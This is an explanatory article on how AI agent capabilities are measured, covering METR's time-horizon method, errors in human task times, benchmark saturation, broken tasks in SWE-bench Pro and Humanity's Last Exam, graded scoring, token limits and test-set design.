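METR's time horizon is less sensitive to the mix of easy and hard tasks than a pass rate, which averages over the whole test set. METR estimates how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and reports the task length at which that chance is 50%.

### From timed attempts to a horizon

METR first gives each task a length t, usually the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it. The professionals it pays to attempt the tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average but don't know the particular project. METR therefore compares them to new hires or freelancers, and thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need in their own job.

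METR then chooses a scaffold for the model using a small development set, runs the agent on a larger test set, and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is 50%. If t is in minutes, α is the log-odds on a one-minute task, and β is the amount by which each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds. Setting the left side to zero gives log₂ t = α/β, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). The horizon for any other success rate q is

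2^((α − ln(q / (1 − q))) / β)

Suppose the slope β is 0.6 per doubling of task length and the 50% horizon is 60 minutes. The log-odds of an 80% success rate are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter, or about 12 minutes. The same curve gives success rates of 65% on half-hour tasks, 35% on two-hour tasks and 14% on eight-hour tasks. A slope of 0.6 is realistic, since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

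The horizon is measured in the time people take to do the work, not the time the agent spends. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR requires each task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### What the task mix still changes

The agent in this example succeeds on 91% of four-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. On a test set with 60% four-minute tasks, 30% one-hour tasks and 10% eight-hour tasks, its pass rate would be 71%. With a 20/30/50 mix, it would be 40%. The fitted horizon would be 60 minutes in both cases, apart from random variation, because extra short tasks make the estimate for short tasks more precise without changing the rest of the curve.

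A fitted time horizon is accurate only if the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the log of task length increases. Suppose an agent solves 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. These rates fit a line exactly, giving a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A new version of the agent solves 40% of the four-hour tasks and has the same success rates as before on the shorter ones. No straight line fits all three of its rates. Although it still solves exactly 50% of one-hour tasks, the best fit gives a 50% horizon of 97 minutes if the test set has equal numbers of tasks at each length, and 128 minutes if it has no one-hour tasks.

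The 80% horizon can even fall when an agent improves. With equal numbers of each task, the new version's 80% horizon is 11 minutes instead of 15, although the new version is no worse at any task length. METR (2026) acknowledges this problem in a note on the method's limitations. A line has only two parameters, so it can't fit the easy and hard ends separately. METR suggests a more flexible curve would be better, but it had treated the 80% horizon as a secondary check and wanted a method readers could easily understand.

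The horizon also depends on which tasks of each length the set includes. An agent may solve most one-hour programming tasks but few one-hour tasks of another kind. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The estimated rate of progress can also change with the tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer models rose. As a result, the estimated doubling time of the leading horizon dropped from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. The old and new figures were also based on slightly different sets of models.

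### Too few long tasks

The tasks in the enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, take people up to about 30 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and the times for most of those 31 are estimated rather than measured.

The original suite had a similar shortage at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that the suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range where the leading models' horizons fell in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could have raised its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without intending to. A commenter replied that six years of earlier results and similar trends in other datasets also supported exponential growth. This is a reasonable defence of the trend, but it doesn't show that any one model's horizon is accurate.

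By early 2026, the leading models were close to the limit of what the enlarged suite could measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. The agent solved 14 of them at least once, but only four reliably.

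The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it. The agent's successes on shorter tasks are good evidence against a horizon of two or three hours, but few tasks are long enough to provide evidence against a horizon of 50 hours. Small errors in the success rate also cause large errors in the horizon. With 19 independent tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. If β is 0.6, the difference between success rates of 50% and 61% corresponds to a 1.7-fold difference in the horizon.

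METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs, then refitting the curve. Adding long tasks narrows the intervals. When the number of tasks of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But the resampling doesn't account for errors in the human completion times, some of which are estimates, so the true uncertainty is larger.

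In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### The November 2026 extension

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of METR's November 2026 update, in which Kinniment and colleagues used the new, longer tasks. According to that account, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

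A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, compared with about threefold at the original study's seven-month doubling time. However, 3.6 months is about 110 days, between METR's January estimates of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The update is therefore better evidence that growth has continued at its recent fast pace than that it has sped up.

The new tasks extend the suite's range, but most of their human completion times are estimates, so a horizon of one working week is less certain than a one-hour horizon based on measured times.

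Task length is also harder to interpret when a task takes weeks. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can hardly share the work of fixing one failing test, but they can build different parts of a month-long software project at the same time. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough might take two months. Her colleague has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take, which would count only the work that people can't do in parallel.

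### Replacing the straight line

Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 language models to test whether task difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They compared a straight-line model with two alternatives. The straight-line model used the same slope β for every agent, an approach that had predicted results better than METR's original method of fitting a separate slope for each.

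Their first alternative replaces log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a curve made of smooth pieces joined together. The curve can be steep in some places and nearly flat in others, but it can't fall as tasks get longer, and all the agents share it. METR had earlier fitted a separate spline for each agent, but this did not improve on the straight line, probably because each agent has too few results to determine a curve.

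The second alternative is an IRT model, a form of the Rasch model in which each task has its own difficulty θ:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · θ

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

Here f gives the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. The family effect allows all the variants in a family to be harder or easier than average, and the task effect does the same for a single task. The model also allows for correlation between repeated runs. An agent's success rate at a given length is its average success rate over the range of difficulties that tasks of that length have.

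Both models produced a curve that is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and nearly straight elsewhere. In the flat stretch, a small gain in ability can produce a large gain in the horizon. If each doubling of task length lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.05, an improvement that raised an agent's success rate from 50% to 55% would multiply its horizon by 16. If each doubling lowered the log-odds by 0.6, the same improvement would lengthen the horizon by only 26%. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less progress than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

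To check that the new models were not just fitting noise, the researchers divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted each model to four groups and tested its predictions on the fifth, repeating this so that each group was tested once. They scored the predictions in four ways, each with three weightings of the tasks. One score tests the 50% horizon directly by penalising every failure on a task shorter than the horizon and every success on a longer one. The version for the 80% horizon penalises failures on shorter tasks four times as heavily as successes on longer ones.

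Both alternatives did better than the straight line on all 12 combinations. The improvement came mostly from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of these models' new horizon estimates are outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual models, the difference in scores was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence comes mainly from combining the models. All three methods gave nearly the same success curves for the strongest models, so the flat stretch affects estimates of past progress more than current estimates.

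The researchers also plotted each agent's ability, α, from the IRT model, without converting it to minutes. After they rescaled these values to match METR's chart, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's published horizons may therefore be a good measure of overall ability on the suite even where the number of minutes is wrong.

Nguyen and Fithian give five conditions for a horizon to be a meaningful measure:

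1. The tasks are representative of the work that the measure is supposed to be about.
2. One number for each task's difficulty and one for each agent's ability are enough to predict success well.
3. Human time means the same thing for every task, and evaluators have measured it accurately.
4. Human time predicts how hard the tasks are for agents.
5. Equal increases in the horizon represent similar gains in ability, wherever they occur on the scale.

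They tested only the last two. Human time was a good predictor across METR's whole suite but a weak one between 2 and 30 minutes, so the fifth condition fails when one of the increases falls within that range. They also see no reason to assume the relationship stays a straight line beyond the 30 hours their data cover. Another flat stretch among week-long tasks could make a modest improvement look dramatic, while a steep stretch could hide a large improvement.

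### Errors in the human times

The third condition is doubtful for the longest tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task for which METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one. It also shows the problem with timing only people who succeed. If one task takes people 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100, their measured times, if both have one, will be about the same, because people who would need much longer than 10 hours rarely finish.

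*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to see how much such problems matter. It allowed for the small number of attempts per task, failed attempts, and tasks where nobody succeeded.

| Change to the human times | Effect on the horizons |
|---|---|
| Include their uncertainty | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Take failed attempts into account | Horizons 28% to 47% longer |
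| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | Horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter |

Accounting for failed attempts lengthens the human times and therefore the time horizons. This correction would raise a 12-hour horizon to between 15 and 18 hours. The larger systematic error would put the same horizon anywhere between about 5 and 28 hours, and that range doesn't include the uncertainty from having few long tasks.

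Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected if the error in the human times is the same for every task. If all the human times are half as long as they should be, every horizon is too, but the ratio between any two horizons is still correct.

An error in the recorded task times that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler's main concern is that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose a task recorded as one minute really takes one minute, but a task recorded as eight hours really takes sixteen, with the error growing steadily on a logarithmic scale between them. There would then be about 11% more doublings between the two tasks than the recorded times imply, and the true doubling time would be about 10% shorter. ErnestScribbler could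 not test this concern without more data from METR.

Random errors in recorded task times also matter at the top of the range. Some of the tasks recorded as longest are easier than they appear because their recorded times are too high. Solving them makes an agent's horizon seem longer than it is. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this could reduce the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. This correction is similar in size to the one for failed attempts but goes in the opposite direction.

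### Which uses of the measure hold up

The horizon is most useful for tracking progress over time on a fixed suite. When horizons double every 3.6 months, even a large error in their scale has a limited effect on dates. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

Forecasts are less reliable because the growth rate can change. At the start of 2026, the leading measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra notes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Her own median forecast was 24 hours, with an 80% chance of less than about 40. By March she had raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The November estimate of about a working week is roughly twice what the old trend implied, although some of the difference could come from the new tasks.

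Time horizons can separate models of very different ability, since the same errors in estimates of human time affect all of them. They are much weaker evidence about models with similar scores. In January, METR estimated horizons of 121 minutes for o3 (interval 74 to 201) and 101 minutes for Claude Opus 4 (interval 58 to 170), and these intervals largely overlap. Comparing such models task by task would be more informative.

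An agent's time horizon is not a good guide to how much of a person's job it can do. Faisal reports an analysis by the investor Ramez Naam of internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon for real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. This comparison shows that METR's horizons can be very inaccurate as predictions for other work. They may still be accurate for METR's own tasks, which differ from employees' tasks in how much context they need and how clearly they define success.

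Horizons at high success rates are harder to estimate than those at 50%. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance on a task of typical difficulty. If half the tasks are two log-odds units easier and half are two units harder, it will succeed on only 66% of them. If its chance on a typical task is 50%, the easier and harder tasks cancel out and it still succeeds on 50% overall.

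But a tenfold error seems unlikely for the leading models. METR fits its curve to results on all tasks of each length, so hard tasks already lower its estimated success rates. Nguyen and Fithian's IRT model explicitly includes differences in difficulty, and its success curves for the strongest models almost matched those of the straight-line model.

Estimating a 99% horizon would be harder still. For the agent with a slope of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, the 99% horizon would be about 18 seconds. METR would need many more very short tasks to measure it, and even a few faulty ones could keep the success rate below 99% at every length.

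Someone deciding whether to give an agent four-hour tasks can avoid some of these problems by looking at its success rate on tasks of about that length. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting these rates for several fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, alongside the horizons. If the curves for two lengths nearly coincide, as they do for 4 and 15 minutes, a rise in the horizon from one length to the other represents little improvement.

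## Ceilings and broken tasks at the hard end

If an agent solves the hardest task in a test set, the results can't show how far its ability extends. This *ceiling effect* is why METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A *floor effect* occurs when the tasks are so hard that weak and moderately strong agents all score close to zero.

The Rasch model shows how much information a ceiling removes. Suppose a test set has 100 equally difficult tasks. An agent with ability four units above their difficulty would solve 98.2% of them, and an agent six units above would solve 99.8%. The expected gap of 1.6 percentage points is only about one standard error. If the tasks were four units harder, the same agents would score 50% and 88%, a gap of more than six standard errors. If the tasks were ten units harder than in the original set, the agents would score 0.2% and 1.8%, and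 the test would again be nearly useless for comparing them.

A floor can also make steady progress look sudden. An agent could improve from six units below the tasks' difficulty to four units below with no visible change in its score, then gain almost 50 points over the next four units of improvement.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks for language models, including some for agents. They call a benchmark saturated if the leading models are statistically tied near the highest achievable score, and stagnant if the models are tied well below it.

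For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio R, and then calculated a saturation index:

S = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 if the five models are tied and close to 0 if they are clearly different. It was at least 0.7, the researchers' threshold for high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% met this threshold, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

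The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. They used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the analysis. A benchmark with 400 questions counts as if it had 20. If its best and fifth-best scores were 80% and 76%, the index would be 0.91, but with the real number of questions it would be 0.15. Switching to the real number left the benchmarks in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation band, out of five.

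The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturated benchmarks from stagnant ones. Because a larger test set has a smaller standard error, the finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated partly follows from the formula.

Akhtar and colleagues expected benchmarks with hidden test questions to saturate more slowly, since developers can't train on the answers. They found no meaningful difference between the 56 public benchmarks and the four private ones, and advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. That advice is sensible, because hiding the questions doesn't stop models from genuinely improving until they can answer them all. But four private benchmarks are too few for a reliable comparison. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the Wilson interval for the true rate would run from 15% to 85%, so hidden tests could saturate much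 more slowly, or faster, than public ones.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, though the researchers caution that age may still explain some of the difference.

### Why the remaining failures are often broken tasks

As agents improve, they solve more of the sound tasks but still fail the impossible ones, so impossible tasks make up a growing share of the failures. If a fraction f of tasks are impossible and an agent solves a fraction p of the rest, the impossible share of its unsolved tasks is

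f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p))

If 5% of 1,000 tasks are impossible and an agent solves 90% of the sound ones, it fails 50 impossible tasks and 95 sound ones. About a third of its failures are therefore on impossible tasks. The table shows how this share changes as agents improve.

| Sound tasks solved | Score | Impossible share of unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
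| 98% | 93.1% | 72% |

Broken tasks therefore have little effect on results while a benchmark is new, but they can account for most failures near the ceiling. They also make progress look smaller. Between the last two rows, the agent's failure rate on sound tasks falls fivefold, from 10% to 2%, but its overall failure rate only halves, from 14.5% to 6.9%.

Audits of hard benchmarks have found many such faults. OpenAI found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed, and later stopped using the benchmark, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI abandons SWE-bench Verified*. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, ranging from undergraduate level in Tier 1 to research level in Tier 4. A May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about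 a third of the problems. A new version the following month corrected 135 problems and removed 12, seven of them from Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

Hard tasks may also be more likely to contain mistakes, since fewer people can check them and they usually have more requirements.

### Filtering for tasks that models fail

Designers who want a difficult benchmark often test current models on candidate tasks and keep the ones the models fail. This removes easy tasks but keeps almost every broken one. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which are broken because the answer key is wrong. If models correctly answer 80% of the other 950, filtering leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 broken ones, which raises the broken share from 5% to 21%.

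The best-known benchmark made this way is *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), a test of expert knowledge across many subjects (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Specialists wrote its 2,500 questions, and the organisers filtered out candidate questions that existing models could answer.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked every question. They accepted 668 without changes, repaired 1,143, and classed the other 689 as uncertain because they could not establish whether the question and answer were valid. Some repairs changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, so they did not affect scores. One repair that did affect scores was to a question about a method for speeding up language models, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the larger model would accept the drafts if the two models were identical.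 The answer key gave a rate below 1, because the two models' calculations use different routines on the graphics chip and give slightly different results, but in theory the rate is exactly 1.

The researchers then compared models' scores on the original and revised versions, using only the questions without images. Scores rose by about 8 to 12 percentage points overall and by 30 to 40 points on items whose question or answer had changed. Together, these gains imply that such items made up about a quarter of the set.

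Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on these questions before the repairs and 49% afterwards, about the same as its implied score of 48% on the unchanged questions. For this model, the faults alone had made these questions seem unusually hard.

The repairs may have raised scores too much. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find errors and suggest corrections, which could have shifted some of the corrected answers towards those that models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

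The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which organised the original exam, have since refined it into HLE-Diamond, a set of 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 has the top score, 68%, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 64%. Both models scored 78% on reasoning, so the gap comes entirely from knowledge, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%.

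Designers can also make an existing benchmark harder by dropping the tasks that models always solve. Artificial Analysis did this with CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, by removing the 30 that seven leading models had answered correctly in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models answered all 30 removed questions correctly, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set. The gap is between four and five questions on both versions, but it is 11 points on the shorter test and 6 on the full set.

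Dropping solved questions therefore saves money and spreads out the scores, but it adds no evidence about the strongest models. It also concentrates any remaining errors, since three faulty questions would be 4% of the full set but 7.5% of the hard subset. CritPt's creators revised the questions, which should have reduced this problem.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's 2026 audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro began with an automated filter that examined each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways.

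In the first review, AI agents investigated each task. They could inspect its code repository, run the tests and study how models had failed, which helped them judge whether an agent could have worked out a missing detail from the surrounding code. After several independent investigations of each task, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken.

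In the second review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They judged it from the instructions, tests and reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis, and referred disagreements for further investigation. The engineers classed 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

The audit found four main types of fault:

| Fault | Problem | Usual effect on scores |
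|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They require details of the code that the instructions don't mention | Lowers them |
| Underspecified instructions | They leave out a requirement that the hidden tests check | Lowers them |
| Misleading instructions | They contradict the tests or point to the wrong behaviour | Lowers them |
| Low-coverage tests | They check too little of the requested feature | Raises them |

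The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The true figure could be higher than either, because both reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it could miss tests that accept incomplete work, which produce few failures.

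Agents can also pass some broken tasks. If they failed every one, the highest possible score would be about 70%, but the best model had already reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Low-coverage tests could explain at most 69 of these passes. The model passed at least 36 others despite a fault that should have made success harder. It may have inferred the missing requirement from the code, guessed it, or memorized the published solution.

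*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole benchmark. The audit judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. This range is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it doesn't include tests that are too lenient.

Auditing only the failures also introduces bias. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, and a review finds that 10 of the 20 tasks it failed were broken. Removing them raises its score to 80 out of 90, or 89%. But if weak tests accepted incomplete work in 10 of the 80 passes, the correct score is 70 out of 90, or 78%, and the partial audit moved the score in the wrong direction. Evaluators can avoid this by also reviewing a random sample of passes.

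### Whether the tasks or the scoring have run out

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that scoring is often a bigger problem than task difficulty when a benchmark saturates, though the usual response is to write harder tasks. Most agent benchmarks score each run only as a pass or a fail. This can provide too little information to separate similar agents, and it gives no credit for doing better than the designers' reference solution.

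The researchers first tested whether leaderboards could separate the best agents. They sorted agents into tiers, each made up of a leader and the agents that were not significantly worse than it. On the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of September 2026, the top ten scored between 76% and 80% and formed a single tier. In September 2024, the top ten had spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. The current top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed one tier, and the top ten on OSWorld-Verified, a computer-use benchmark, formed two. None of the three current leaderboards had a statistically significant gap between neighbouring agents in its top ten.

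On SWE-bench Verified, errors in the tests were larger than the gaps between agents. Dong and colleagues used results for the top 30 agents from an earlier project that had strengthened the benchmark's tests. The stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's patches that had passed the original tests, and the share ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. An agent that scored 78% would fall to 64% if it lost 17.7% of its passes.

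The stronger tests reduced the top tier from 23 agents to five, so better grading revealed a leading group. But it didn't rank neighbouring agents reliably. Regrading reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose scores had differed, about as many as deleting the same share of passes at random did.

The top ten agents together solved 91% of the tasks, more than any one of them, so these ties don't mean that agents had reached the highest score possible. The official leaderboard also omits some of the strongest results. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 5 had solved about 96% of the tasks by September 2026, so the cluster of scores between 76% and 80% partly reflects which agents the leaderboard includes.

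Dong and colleagues used ALE-Bench to test the effect of giving no credit above the reference. The benchmark has 40 programming contests in which solutions can keep improving, such as finding a better delivery route. Its official score, based on contest performance, separated the top ten models into three tiers. The researchers then rescored the same runs as pass or fail, counting a run as a pass if it at least matched the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten formed a single tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, but they received no extra credit for it.

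Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score removed the ceiling effect for models released after 2025, and the top ten of them split into two tiers. But it also created a floor effect, with 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scoring zero on every contest.

Dong and colleagues propose graded credit instead. Let J be the quantity that a task measures, such as contest points or speed, J_base a weak baseline and J_ref the reference:

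score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

The score can't go below 0 or above 3, and a run that fails a basic validity check gets 0. If the baseline is 1,000 points and the reference is 2,000, runs with 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 points get scores of 1, 2 and 3. With a pass mark of 2,000, all three would get the same result. The logarithm gives equal credit for each doubling, and the upper limit stops a few extreme results from dominating the average.

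On ALE-Bench, graded credit restored the three tiers. Partial credit for runs below the median human did not restore them, so the useful information was in how far runs exceeded the median. The table compares the number of tiers among the top ten models on four benchmarks, except that SWE-fficiency had only seven models. AlgoTune and SWE-fficiency ask agents to make programs run faster, and MLE-bench uses machine learning competitions.

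| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers with pass/fail | Tiers with graded credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |

Graded credit clearly helped only on ALE-Bench, and that case is partly artificial because the benchmark never used pass/fail scoring. The result shows that a crude score can hide differences between models that a good set of tasks could reveal, but not that crude scoring is why existing benchmarks have saturated. MLE-bench, which officially grades runs as pass or fail, separated the models slightly better without graded credit.

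Many tasks also have no quantity to grade. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the 89 tests in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a measurement with a threshold, but found none that do in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from τ²-bench. A bug fix is usually right or wrong, so for these benchmarks the remedies are more accurate tests and more tasks.

When a test measures a value, recording it takes little work and can reveal large differences between models that all pass. The researchers reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models, changing the tests only to print the measured value. In one task, which asks for a faster financial calculation, three models passed every time. Claude Opus 5's median solution was 10.9 times faster than the original program, while the other two models' solutions were 1.3 times faster. This is useful evidence about the quality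 of their work, but only harder tasks could show whether Claude Opus 5 can do tasks that the others can't.

Scoring models on consistency can also spread out their results. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, has 544 simple questions grouped in families of four, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. It reports that the top five models answer 96% to 98% of individual questions correctly, but score between 80.5% and 92.4% when they must get a whole family right. Much of the wider range comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. If the questions were independent, success rates of 96% and 98% would produce family scores of 85% and 92%.

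### Token limits

A sound task can also look impossible because the evaluator stopped the agent too early. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, tested agents with different token limits. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro by about 25%. In AISI's own suite of short cybersecurity tasks, agents solved about 8% of tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens.

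Token limits affect long tasks most. AISI compared human completion time with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each task, for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes people twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. No model completed one simulated cyberattack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

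A fixed limit therefore makes the success curve fall too steeply and shortens the estimated time horizon. For the leading models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. A low limit can also understate the pace of progress. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the higher limit made the growth trend among models released over the previous year about 60% steeper.

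More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual token limit. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work, for example by running code, and help little when feedback is weak or absent.

Evaluators can detect the problem by recording which runs ended at the limit and repeating those with a higher one. If the pass rate rises, the original score is a lower bound on what the agent can do. The lower limit may still suit an estimate of how well the agent would perform for a customer who won't pay for more. For judging whether an agent could carry out a serious cyberattack, the relevant limit is what an attacker could afford.

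## Building a test set that covers the full range

Many benchmarks began with whatever tasks were available, as SWE-bench did with merged code changes. Designers can instead decide on the mix first and then find tasks that fit it:

1. State the target domain and the claim that the score should support.
2. Draw a grid with a row for each skill and a column for each difficulty level.
3. Set the number of tasks in each cell.
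4. Write or collect more tasks than the cells need.
5. Check that every task is solvable, and measure its difficulty.
6. Move tasks to the cells where they belong, and fill the gaps.
7. Freeze the set.
8. Add harder tasks before agents solve the top level.

### A small grid

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its software requests an agent could complete without help. It limits the domain to requests that take an employee up to four hours, so the score won't be evidence about longer projects. From a sample of last year's requests, it estimates how common each kind is:

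| | Under 15 min | 15–60 min | 1–4 hours | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 30% | 15% | 5% | 50% |
| Adding features | 10% | 15% | 5% | 30% |
| Changing databases | 10% | 6% | 4% | 20% |
| All skills | 50% | 36% | 14% | 100% |

The company can afford 180 tasks. If it divides them in proportion to real work, short bug fixes get 54 tasks and long database changes get only 7. If it divides them equally, each of the nine cells gets 20.

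Seven tasks, or even 20, are too few to measure a single cell well. At a success rate of 50%, the standard errors are 19 and 11 percentage points. Reducing the error to five points would take 100 tasks per cell, or 900 in total. The company should therefore report results for whole rows and columns. With 20 tasks per cell, each row and column has 60 tasks and a standard error of at most 6.5 points, provided the tasks aren't variants of one another.

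### Which allocation suits which question

A result is most informative about an agent's ability when the agent was about equally likely to succeed or fail. In the Rasch model, the chance of success p rises with ability at a rate of p(1−p) per unit. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is also p(1−p). Statisticians define the Fisher information from one result as the square of the first quantity divided by the second:

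[p(1−p)]² / p(1−p) = p(1−p)

The information a task gives about an agent's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of solving the task. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when it is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 when it is 99%. One task that an agent has an even chance of solving gives about as much information as 25 tasks that it solves 99% of the time. The information from independent tasks adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total.

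Suppose an agent solves 90% of the company's short tasks, 50% of the medium ones and 10% of the long ones, whatever skill they involve. The table compares three ways of dividing the 180 tasks. The average success rate weights each level by its share of real work. The last column is for a stronger agent, which solves 99% of short tasks, 90% of medium ones and 50% of long ones.

| Allocation | Short / medium / long tasks | Standard error of average success rate | Chance of solving no long task | Information about this agent | Information about the stronger agent |
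|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to real work | 90 / 65 / 25 | 2.9 points | 7% | 26.6 | 13.2 |
| Equal per cell | 60 / 60 / 60 | 3.1 points | 0.2% | 25.8 | 21.1 |
| Mostly medium | 20 / 140 / 20 | 3.8 points | 12% | 38.6 | 17.8 |

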